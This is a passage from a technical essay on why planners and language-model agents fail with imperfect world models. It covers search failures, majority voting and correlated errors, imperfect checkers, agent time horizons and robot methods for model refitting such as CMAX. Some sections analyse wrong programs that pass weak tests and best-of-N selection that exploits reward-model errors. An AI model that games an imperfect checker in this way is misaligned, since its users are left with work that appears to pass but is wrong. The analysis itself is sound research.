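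The *IMWM* test with true dynamics kept the same goal measure and the same budget of 9,000 imagined sequences. Success at pushing a cube rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent, so perfect prediction removed about a third of the failures. In TwoRoom, success fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent. *IMWM* logged the planner's search at two points, and in 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes and 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes, neither log contained a sequence that would have reached the goal. When the planner did have such a sequence, the goal measure nearly always ranked one first.

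The cube planner failed a third of the time, and changing where its search started helped more than training a better model. With the original learned model and the same number of imagined sequences, starting from a similar recorded demonstration raised success to 88.3 percent on the cube task and to 98.2 percent in TwoRoom. On Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, the same change lowered success from 83.2 to 64.8 percent, so a poor starting point can also lead to worse plans.

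A theorem in *IMWM* shows how a search can fail even with a perfect model and a perfect goal measure. Suppose that a plan consists of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, that it succeeds only if it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a hidden target, and that each trial in the model reveals only success or failure. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere, a planner that runs $n$ such trials and then acts succeeds with probability at most

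$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m,$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. For $m = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 9,000 trials, this is about two in a million. Ten times as many trials raise the limit tenfold, but so many extra decisions can enter a longer plan that no realistic budget keeps up. Real planners do better because their scores also tell them when they are getting warmer.

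The term "search failure" is slightly misleading because the goal measure also guides the search. The cross-entropy method builds each round on the best-scoring plans from the last, so a goal measure can rank a finished solution first and still steer the search away from it. Straight-line distance, for example, would steer the cart into the bay before the search sampled the way round. Jia and colleagues would label this a search failure because the known solution scores best, and the episodes in *IMWM* with no successful candidate could have the same cause. Singh's results on distant goals in TwoRoom, described earlier, suggest that this problem can occur in practice. More computation may eventually find the solution, but a better goal measure could help find it sooner.

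### From simulated tasks to real ones

These experiments show that a planner with perfect predictions can still fail, and that a larger search can improve predicted results much more than real ones. Neither conclusion depends on the details of a simulator, but the share of failures caused by search does. Search failures made up most of the failures on Push-T and none on Metaworld, and rounding a model's weights was enough to make them the minority on Push-T. These percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for other systems, such as a warehouse cart.

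There is little evidence from real robots. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* repeated its ranking test on 2,958 recorded episodes of a real robot arm. The models it had trained could rank the recorded actions reliably only for targets at most five recorded steps away, and some models had an even shorter limit. But these steps aren't the same length as those in simulation, and no model controlled the arm. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Jia and colleagues tested two models that had been trained on real-robot data. All the models' failures there were scoring failures, but a robot that stood still would have passed 69 of the 90 tasks.

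Diagnosis is also unusually easy in a simulator, where an experimenter can restore the exact starting state, execute hundreds of rejected plans and replace the model with the simulator itself. None of this is possible in a warehouse, but a rough version of the known-solution test would still work. Someone drives the cart to the door by hand and records the route, and the planner scores it on the map. If it scores higher than every route the planner considered, a longer search or a better starting point is worth trying. If it scores lower than the route that failed, the engineers should compare both routes with the floor before they buy more computing power.

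## Repeated attempts by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as writing a line of code or calling a tool. Its world model is whatever the language model learned in training, plus the text in its prompt. Because the language model picks its words partly at random, attempts at the same task can turn out differently, and an obvious strategy is to run the agent many times and keep the best or most common result. But an attempt that produces no new observation tests a plan only against the agent's world model. Repeating such attempts can remove mistakes that vary between them, but not a mistake that they all make.

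### Independent slips and shared errors

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the agent slips on 1 percent of them, and a single slip ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 percent of the time. Now let three copies of the agent answer each step and take the majority's answer. If their slips are independent, the vote goes wrong only when at least two copies slip on the same step, which has a probability of

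$$3\,(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

The whole task then succeeds about 74 percent of the time. With five copies, it succeeds 99 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of an error that all copies share, perhaps because they misread the same instruction. When this happens, they all vote for the same wrong answer. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without error is therefore at most $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent, however many copies vote.

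Most real errors are partly shared. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If each of $N$ copies is right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two copies, the share of copies that are right has a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big).$$

By this measure, $N$ correlated copies are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred copies are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more copies can never raise that number above ten.

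Different language models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of spreading attempts across them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which is a reason to mix developers. It also found that accurate models share more errors than weak ones, so the benefit of mixing may shrink as models improve.

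### A million steps without an error

The most impressive success of voting so far is on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had asked a single language model for the whole list of moves, and success collapsed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake by splitting it up as far as possible:

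1. Each call to the language model handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the present position of the disks.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any answer that has the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens (fragments of words), because such answers are more often wrong.
4. The program keeps calling the model until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It then passes the winning position to the next step.

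If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, the vote fails about once in a million steps. The 1,000-step task above would then succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a simple vote of three. The vote would need about 3.06 calls per step on average, because the program makes extra calls only when answers disagree.

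Each additional vote in the required lead makes a failure 99 times rarer, so the lead only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, and the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. This depends on splitting the task finely. If each call had to return 1,000 moves, two answers would rarely match in full, and with a 1 percent slip rate the paper's formula gives a cost more than ten thousand times as high.

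Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt gives exact rules and a working strategy, the whole state of the puzzle fits in a short description, and a program can compare two answers character by character. The experimenters also knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the slip rate in advance and choose $k$ to match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle. Their experiment tests whether language models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the copies would probably have agreed on wrong moves.

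The errors were also nearly independent. In two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong in both. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting. When the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors. On another task, a single step that most copies of the model get wrong would ruin the result.

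### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

Mistakes within a single attempt are often not independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

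Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The model was less accurate when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a conversation full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

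Making models larger solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not get worse. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the text, or because the program removed their earlier working from the conversation. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

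For a model with this weakness, starting over is better than continuing an attempt that has gone wrong. The Towers of Hanoi system started over at every move, because each call received only the current position and the previous move.

Reasoning also helped more than voting when the model had to add many numbers in one turn. Without writing out its steps, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up to 432. Majority voting helped only marginally, plausibly because copies that all skip the intermediate sums share the same weakness. These were leading models in 2025 and the task is artificial, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current agents on real work.

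### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A vote returns the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote among thousands of attempts is almost never right, even though the right answer is almost certainly among them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that only a checker that recognises correct answers can make use of the growing chance that at least one attempt is right.

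An agent with a checker can keep trying until an answer passes. Suppose each attempt is right and passes with probability $a$, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability $f$. The first answer to pass is then right with probability $a/(a+f)$, which is 83 percent when $a = 0.10$ and $f = 0.02$. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not make that answer more likely to be right, so this agent can never match one that is right 90 percent of the time on its first attempt.

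In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that an imperfect checker limits what repeated attempts can achieve. They had language models write programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and used its original tests as the checker. A much larger set of tests then showed that some of the programs that had passed were wrong. Weaker models wrote such programs more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

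They also calculated how many attempts were worthwhile if a wrong program that passes the tests does harm. The best number was often below ten, even when computation was free, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a passing program is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number was zero. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so better tests would weaken it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined three sets of coding problems and replicated the link between weak models and wrong programs that pass.

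Adding tests may not help if their author shares the programmer's misunderstanding. Suppose a task description wrongly states that a list is always sorted. If one model writes the programs, another writes the tests, and both believe the description, the programs will fail on unsorted lists and the tests will not include any. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied such false premises with 64 candidate programs per problem. On an extended version of HumanEval, raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the tests led to a wrong choice of program. On another set of problems, the extra tests reduced wrong choices modestly.

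Many answers, such as essays or plans, have no tests to pass. For these, best-of-$N$ selection draws $N$ answers and returns the one scored highest by a reward model, a program trained to estimate quality. This selection is subject to the optimizer's curse, and a large $N$ can also make the result worse. For example, suppose that 20 percent of answers are right, one in 1,000 is wrong but scores above every right answer, and the rest are wrong and score below the right ones. The best of 25 answers is then right about 97 percent of the time, but the best of 1,000 is right only about 37 percent of the time, because a sample that large usually includes a high-scoring wrong answer.

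Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this rise and fall on school mathematics problems. They also proved a limit for every method that selects answers with an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error on the language model's answers, and let $C$ measure how rarely the language model produces the answers of the policy it is compared with. If that policy always gives an answer that the language model produces once in 100 attempts, $C$ is 100. In the worst case, any method loses at least

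$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with that policy, however much computation it uses. For $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.125 on a scale where a perfect answer might earn 1.

Huang and colleagues also devised a method that does not get worse as $N$ grows, although the limit above still applies. The method favours answers with high scores but caps how strongly it favours answers that the language model rarely gives, since the reward model's largest errors may be on those answers.

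### Failure rates and task length

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It times software engineers on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates each agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long engineers take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks in human time, not how long the agent works.

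Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. With a time horizon of $T$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T},$$

so doubling the length squares the chance of success. This is what one would expect if a task consisted of many parts and a failure in any of them were final. The formula predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

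Human success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. People succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks (Ord's figure of 6.25 percent is an error), but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

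Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, in which a value of $k$ below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. He found that $k$ was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

Ord may have given up the constant failure rate too soon, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that an agent's horizon is 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest, with a constant failure rate on each half. The agent succeeds on 47 percent of all 100-minute tasks and 44 percent of all 200-minute tasks. With a single constant failure rate for all tasks, success would have fallen from 47 percent to 22 percent. The failure rate seems to fall only because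 the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kinds of curve usually fitted to success against task length cannot rule it out.

Running the same task twice can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, completing a task twice in a row is as hard as completing one twice as long, so the horizon for two successes should be half the ordinary one. It should be less than half if the rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. Five leading models in an older release of the data showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer release, those signs disappeared when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed with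 real people. The method assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. A seemingly rising rate could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

The benefit of repeated attempts depends more on how similar their outcomes are than on the shape of the curve. According to Zhao, 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. At an agent's 50 percent horizon, four attempts would include at least one success 94 percent of the time if they were independent, but only 50 percent of the time if the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the others. The true figure lies between these two.

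Measured horizons have grown from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The human completion times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29 percent of them are experts' estimates, used because valid timings were not available. They also find that increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

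A long 50 percent horizon is also weak evidence that an agent can do long tasks reliably. If an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours fails at a constant rate, it will reach 99 percent success only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Hamilton's curve with $k = 0.6$ lowers that limit to about 50 seconds. The curve that METR uses fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows which curve to believe.

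### Exact checkers and the world

Repeated attempts are most useful when a checker is exact. A proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so an agent that finds a valid one in 1 percent of independent tries has a 99 percent chance of finding one within 459 attempts. If the checker sometimes rejects a valid proof, the agent only needs more attempts. Repetition still doesn't help when the agent has no real chance of proving the theorem.

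Software tests are this dependable only when passing them is the whole goal. However, running a test can also reveal something the agent did not predict, such as how an unfamiliar library behaves.

Many plans cannot be checked this way before somebody carries them out. Suppose a language model plans the warehouse cart's route from the map that omits the wet patch. Even if a hundred copies of the model all chose the main aisle, and a proof checker confirmed that it was the shortest route on the map, the cart would still arrive 30 moves late.

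Even a few known outcomes can make votes more useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers and found that shared errors make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. It proposes using a small set of trusted judgements to choose between a plain majority vote and methods that give less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together. For the cart, a record of past deliveries could serve as the trusted set, but only if some of those deliveries used the main aisle.

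## What trials in the world repair, and what they cost

The cart's drive down the main aisle is a trial in the world, and the 30 extra moves don't match its map. What the cart changes in response determines how much its later deliveries improve. It can correct only its estimate of its position, correct the map, or keep the faulty map and avoid the place where the prediction failed.

### Replanning corrects the position but not the map

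The cart whose model is wrong by one centimetre on every move ends up a metre off course if it follows a 100-move plan to the end. If it measures its position and replans after every ten moves, its error never exceeds ten centimetres. Robots that don't search through a world model also act in short stretches. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose neural network outputs 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. The robot might execute the first 20 before the network processes new camera images.

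The cart's model stays the same, so the same error recurs on every stretch of every delivery. Replanning can even leave an agent stuck. *CMAX* (2020), a blog post by the roboticist Anirudh Vemula, describes a robot that must carry an object past an obstacle. The robot's model treats the object as light, but it is heavy, so the arm reaches its torque limit partway up. The planner then replans from the arm's true position with the same model, so it returns the same impossible path.

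### Refitting the model on the agent's own data

To stop repeating an error, the agent can refit its model to new data. Engineers could collect a large data set beforehand, fit the model once, and plan with it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can fail even when the model fits the data well. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner chooses and $\pi'$ any other policy. The extra cost of $\hat\pi$ is at most

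$$\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the amount by which the model prefers $\pi'$ to the chosen policy, $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the training data, and $H$ is a multiplier like the one in the simulation lemma. The number $c_\pi$ compares where a policy goes with where the data came from. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the policy's share of visits and the data's share.

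Suppose only one recorded move in 1,000 comes from the side aisle, but the new plan spends half its moves there. Then $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 500, and a model with a tiny average error on the recorded moves can still be disastrously wrong in the side aisle. The engineers can't avoid this by matching the data to the plan, because they don't have the plan yet. The planner's tendency to exploit the model's errors makes the mismatch worse. Sampling every state and action equally often limits the ratio, but with 1,000 positions and four actions it can still reach 4,000.

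Ross and Bagnell's remedy extends DAgger, an earlier method for learning from demonstrations. For the cart, it works as follows:

1. Fit a map to the existing data and plan with it. The map omits the wet patch, so the cart chooses the main aisle.
2. Collect new data in the world, half from driving the current plan and half from another source, such as a human driver. The cart records its slow crossing.
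3. Add the new data to all the old data and refit the map. It now predicts 130 moves for the main aisle.
4. Plan again and return to step 2. The cart now takes the side aisle and earns 88 points.

The guarantee for this method no longer includes $c_{\hat\pi}$. The remaining loss depends on $c_{\pi'}$, on the lowest error that any available model could achieve on the collected data, and on a term that shrinks with more rounds. The method therefore finds a good policy if at least one available model fits the data well. If none does, the engineers know that they need a different kind of model, which they could not learn from fitting once.

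The human driver's half of the data can reveal errors like the removed pallet, which don't show up in data from a cart that follows only its own plans. Ross and Bagnell use equal amounts of data from the driver and the cart so that the cart's data can't outweigh the driver's. In their tests, an earlier algorithm that used expert data only in the first round improved for a while and then levelled off.

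The tests used a simulated helicopter with 21 numbers in its state and four controls. To learn to hover, each method collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds, or for 100 rounds when the controls had a delay that the model could not represent. Refitting did better than the batch approach with all three sources of exploration data tested. The batch approach hovered well with only one source in each setting. Refitting eventually also did better than the expert controller, whose linear approximation was poor far from the hovering position. This result supports the theory, because the refitted model was also linear but was fitted to the states that its own policy visited.

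### Planning around places where the model has failed

Refitting is difficult when the model is a complex physics simulator that engineers can't adjust while the robot is working. CMAX, which *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) introduced, never changes the model's predictions. It changes only the costs that the planner assigns to actions. Suppose that the wet patch spans the main aisle and begins 40 moves in:

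1. The cart plans with its map, makes one move, and compares the result with the prediction. For 40 moves they agree.
2. On the next move, the wheels spin and the cart falls short. CMAX adds this position and action to a list of incorrect transitions.
3. It raises the cost of every transition on the list to a very high number, such as the total number of states.
4. The cart plans again. The cheapest route no longer crosses the patch, so the cart backs out and takes the side aisle.

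This delivery takes 193 moves: 40 in, one that fails, 40 back and 112 by the side aisle. It earns 7 points, while driving on through the puddle would have earned 70. CMAX reacts to any wrong prediction, however little the error matters. If the cart keeps the list, it takes the side aisle from the start next time and earns 88. One failed prediction is enough for this, whereas learning the true dynamics of a transition in $N$ dimensions can take at least $N$ observations, as *CMAX* points out.

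CMAX guarantees that the agent reaches its goal within

$$|S|\,(|X| + 1)$$

moves, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|X|$ the number of incorrect transitions. With 1,000 states and nine incorrect transitions, this allows 10,000 moves, so it guarantees arrival but not punctuality. The proof assumes that actions have fixed results and that the planner's initial estimates never exceed the true cost of reaching the goal. Most importantly, there must always be a route that contains no transition already on the list. A spring-loaded door breaks this condition if the model treats it as an ordinary door, because every way of opening it contradicts the model.

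In large state spaces, CMAX also penalises the same action in all states within a set radius. If the radius is too small, the robot needs many trials to map the fault, but if it is too large, CMAX may block the only route to the goal. With suitable settings, a physical PR2 robot carried the heavy object behind the obstacle instead of over it. In another test, it reached its target despite a broken joint that was represented as working in its model. These tests show that the method can work outside a simulator, but both tasks had an alternative route.

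### Learning when a faulty route is still worth taking

*CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2021) drops the requirement for an alternative route. The agent learns the total cost of using each incorrect transition by observing what happens afterwards. The planner uses that estimate for transitions on the list and the old model for the rest. Once the cart has learned that the wet aisle takes 130 moves, it uses the side aisle, which takes 112. If the side aisle took 150 moves, the cart would drive through the puddle every time, while CMAX would keep taking the detour.

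The guarantee now requires an optimistic model, one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. With such a model, the agent reaches the goal within $|S|^3$ moves on every repetition and, after enough repetitions, follows a route with the lowest possible cost. The map without the wet patch is optimistic because water only slows the cart down. The guarantee doesn't cover the map that still shows the removed pallet, because that map can overestimate the cost.

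In a simulated test, a robot had to drive 200 laps of a track with five icy patches missing from its model. CMAX completed all the laps on only two of ten such tracks. Once the robot was on the ice, every action made it skid, so CMAX penalised every way out. CMAX++ completed all the laps on all ten tracks, although its early laps were slower. An adaptive version, which follows CMAX at first and gradually switches to CMAX++, also completed them all and was faster than both. Each track had 160,000 states, so the guarantee allowed about $4 \times 10^{15}$ moves per lap, but every lap in these runs took fewer than 10,000. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the bound that the method is practical.

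Another simulation repeated the heavy-object task 20 times in each of five settings. The table gives the average number of steps in successful attempts.

| Method | Steps, first repetition | Steps, 20th repetition | Successes, 20th repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 17.8 | 15.0 | 1 of 5 |
| CMAX++ | 17.0 | 10.8 | 5 of 5 |
| Adaptive CMAX++ | 17.8 | 10.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Model corrected from nearby observations | 40.6 | 12.4 | 5 of 5 |
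| Model corrected by a neural network | 56.0 | 37.5 | 2 of 5 |
| Q-learning (learns values, not dynamics) | 172.4 | 10.2 | 4 of 5 |

Planning around the fault saved the most on the first repetition. By the 20th, a model corrected from nearby observations did almost as well as CMAX++. Correcting the model may therefore be worthwhile despite worse early results if the agent will repeat a task many times, though five settings are too few to measure the difference precisely.

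### The value lost to a wrong linear model

An agent can also use a wrong model to correct its plan. Suppose the cart must roll ten metres, and its model predicts one metre per unit of throttle when the real figure is 0.8. A planner that relies only on the model applies ten units every time, and the cart always stops two metres short. Iterative learning control, an engineering method for repeated tasks, also starts with ten units but uses each result to adjust the next attempt. Because the cart stopped two metres short, it uses the model to calculate a correction of two units, and the cart reaches 9.6 metres. It then adds 0.4 units, and the cart reaches 9.92. Each attempt reduces the error to a fifth of its previous size, even though the model stays the same.

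Vemula, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control*, calculated how much value each approach can lose in linear systems with quadratic costs. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the model's error about how the state changes by itself, and $\epsilon_B$ its error about the effect of the controls. If the model is wrong only at the first step, the worst-case losses are proportional to

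$$(\epsilon_A + \epsilon_A^2 + \epsilon_B + \epsilon_B^2)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B)^2$$

for the naive planner and iterative learning control respectively. When both errors are 0.1, these expressions equal 0.048 and 0.040, so there is little to gain from iterating. When both errors are 1, they equal 16 and 4. If the model is wrong at every step, the errors accumulate over the plan, and the extra terms in the naive planner's bound accumulate with them.

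These are upper limits on the loss, so they don't prove that iterating helps in every case. The model must also be roughly right about which direction the controls act in. If more throttle moved the cart backwards when the model predicted forwards, each correction would increase the error. In a simulation of a pendulum whose model had the wrong mass, both approaches did about equally well up to a mass error of 0.07. Iterative learning control stayed close to the best possible result up to 0.15, then also got worse.

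Vemula's doctoral thesis, *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees on Task Completeness* (2022), uses this analysis to support changing the planner's behaviour during execution, as CMAX and CMAX++ do. The support is indirect, because the theorems concern iterative learning control. The thesis ends with TOMS, an algorithm that does refit the model, but to improve task performance instead of prediction accuracy. This addresses the objective mismatch described earlier.

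### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare fault

None of these methods can repair a fault that hasn't occurred yet. Suppose that a fault strikes each run independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the fault is rarer than $p$, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

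It takes 2,995 clean runs to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. At ten deliveries a day, that is about ten months of testing. A thousand clean runs would be much weaker evidence, because a cart with this fault has a 37 percent chance of completing them without trouble. If the fault occurs once during the test, the total needed rises to about 4,740 runs. If engineers then change the software, the count strictly speaking starts again, because they have a new system.

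A hundred identical carts could finish 3,000 deliveries in three days, but the trial works only if those deliveries are a fair sample of the conditions the carts will meet. If the fault occurs only on humid summer days, three days of deliveries in January will not reveal it, however many carts run.

### Results that come late or explain little

When the cart arrives 30 moves late, the cause could be a wet floor, a worn tyre or a weak battery. If the planner switches to the side aisle to avoid a wet floor, a weak battery will still slow the cart. Robots often get even less information. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a human supervisor marks each attempt as a success or a failure. At 50 actions per second, a ten-second attempt contains 500 actions, and its single mark doesn't identify which one was at fault. A yes-or-no result can at best halve a list of equally likely explanations, so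 singling out one of 1,000 takes about ten well-chosen trials. CMAX gets more information from each attempt by checking every move, which shows where the model failed but not why.

When each trial depends on the last, the delays add up. Suppose a new tyre shows wear only after six months, and the engineers use each result to design the next version. Ten versions take five years, even with a thousand carts. The same limit applies to Ross and Bagnell's method. Many helicopters could share the 100 transitions within a round, but each round uses the policy from the round before, so the 50 or 100 rounds must happen in sequence. Parallel trials can also interfere, as two carts would if they tested the same narrow aisle at once.

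### How much practice robots need now

Recent robots can adapt to a task in minutes or hours if they start with enough knowledge. Xu and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence began with a large neural network trained on many manipulation tasks and adapted it to a new task with a few demonstrations. They then froze it and trained two much smaller networks on the robot. One adjusts the actions the large network proposes, with a penalty for straying far from them, and the other estimates how well the adjusted actions will work.

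The test tasks were installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Minutes to a few hours of real practice made the hardest part of a task up to three times faster. Success at a difficult screw insertion rose from 20 to 65 percent. If an attempt and its reset take 30 seconds, three hours allow 360 attempts, which is enough to learn a better movement. But even 360 successes in a row would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 0.8 percent.

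Other systems learn less from live practice. *RL-100* (2025) describes a method that learns mostly from recorded data, then uses a small amount of new practice to raise success from about 90 percent to 99 percent or more. Confirming a success rate above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 successes in a row, compared with 29 for a rate above 90 percent, so testing the last improvement may take more trials than achieving it.

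Feedback from a world model can also replace some practice. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot trained by imitation succeeded in 43.4 percent of attempts, averaged over four real tasks. Further training with feedback from a world model raised this to 75.1 percent, though the robot still failed about half the time on Push-T. *VLRLA* (2026) reports improvement without changing the network's parameters, by including a record of earlier attempts and their rewards in the network's input. In both cases, finding out whether the robot had improved still required trials in the world.

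### Getting more from each trial

Computation and trials can partly substitute for each other, because a good model shows what to change after a failure. Vemula's blog post quotes an example from Abbeel, Quigley and Ng. Only driving a car reveals that it drifts too far to the left, but even a very poor model of the car is enough to work out which way to turn the wheel.

With a better model, the rolling cart needs fewer drives to reach its target. If the real distance per unit of throttle is a fraction $e$ below the model's prediction, the error after $n$ drives is $10e^n$ metres. Stopping within a millimetre of the target takes 14 drives with $e = 0.5$, six with $e = 0.2$, and three with $e = 0.02$. Reducing the model's error from 50 percent to 2 percent therefore saves 11 drives, but saving two more, so that the first drive succeeds, would require reducing the error by another factor of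 200, to one part in 10,000.

A model can also help the agent choose which trial to run. If the cart arrives late, another drive down the same aisle will probably be late too, whether the floor or a tyre is at fault. Sending a different cart down that aisle can distinguish the two causes, because that cart should be late only if the floor is at fault. Choosing a trial this way requires only computation, but it fails if the model can't represent the true cause.

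The savings can be largest for rare faults. Suppose the once-in-1,000 fault occurs when the cart slips on a freshly mopped floor. A cleaner mops just before one delivery in 100, and the cart slips on one in ten of those. An engineer who knows this can mop before every test and needs only 29 fault-free runs instead of about 3,000. Those 29 runs give no evidence about faults with other causes, and a fault whose trigger nobody suspects still requires about 3,000 runs.

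## Errors that repeated trials do not remove

Refitting a model to new data finds a good policy only if some available model fits those data well. Suppose the cart's model has one adjustable number, the share of moves lost to slipping, which applies to the whole floor. The main aisle is 100 squares long, and the side aisle is 112. The main aisle takes 130 moves every time, so the fitted share is 23 percent. The model then predicts 130 moves for the main aisle and about 146 for the side aisle, which is dry and would actually take 112.

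The cart can repeat this delivery a thousand times without observing anything that contradicts its model, while earning 70 points a day instead of 88. The model is misspecified because it uses one slip rate for both aisles, and no single rate fits both. A forced trip down the side aisle would contradict the model, but refitting the slip rate would not change the cart's choice. Whatever the rate, the model lengthens both routes by the same factor, so the cart always chooses the shorter one.

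### The least bad model

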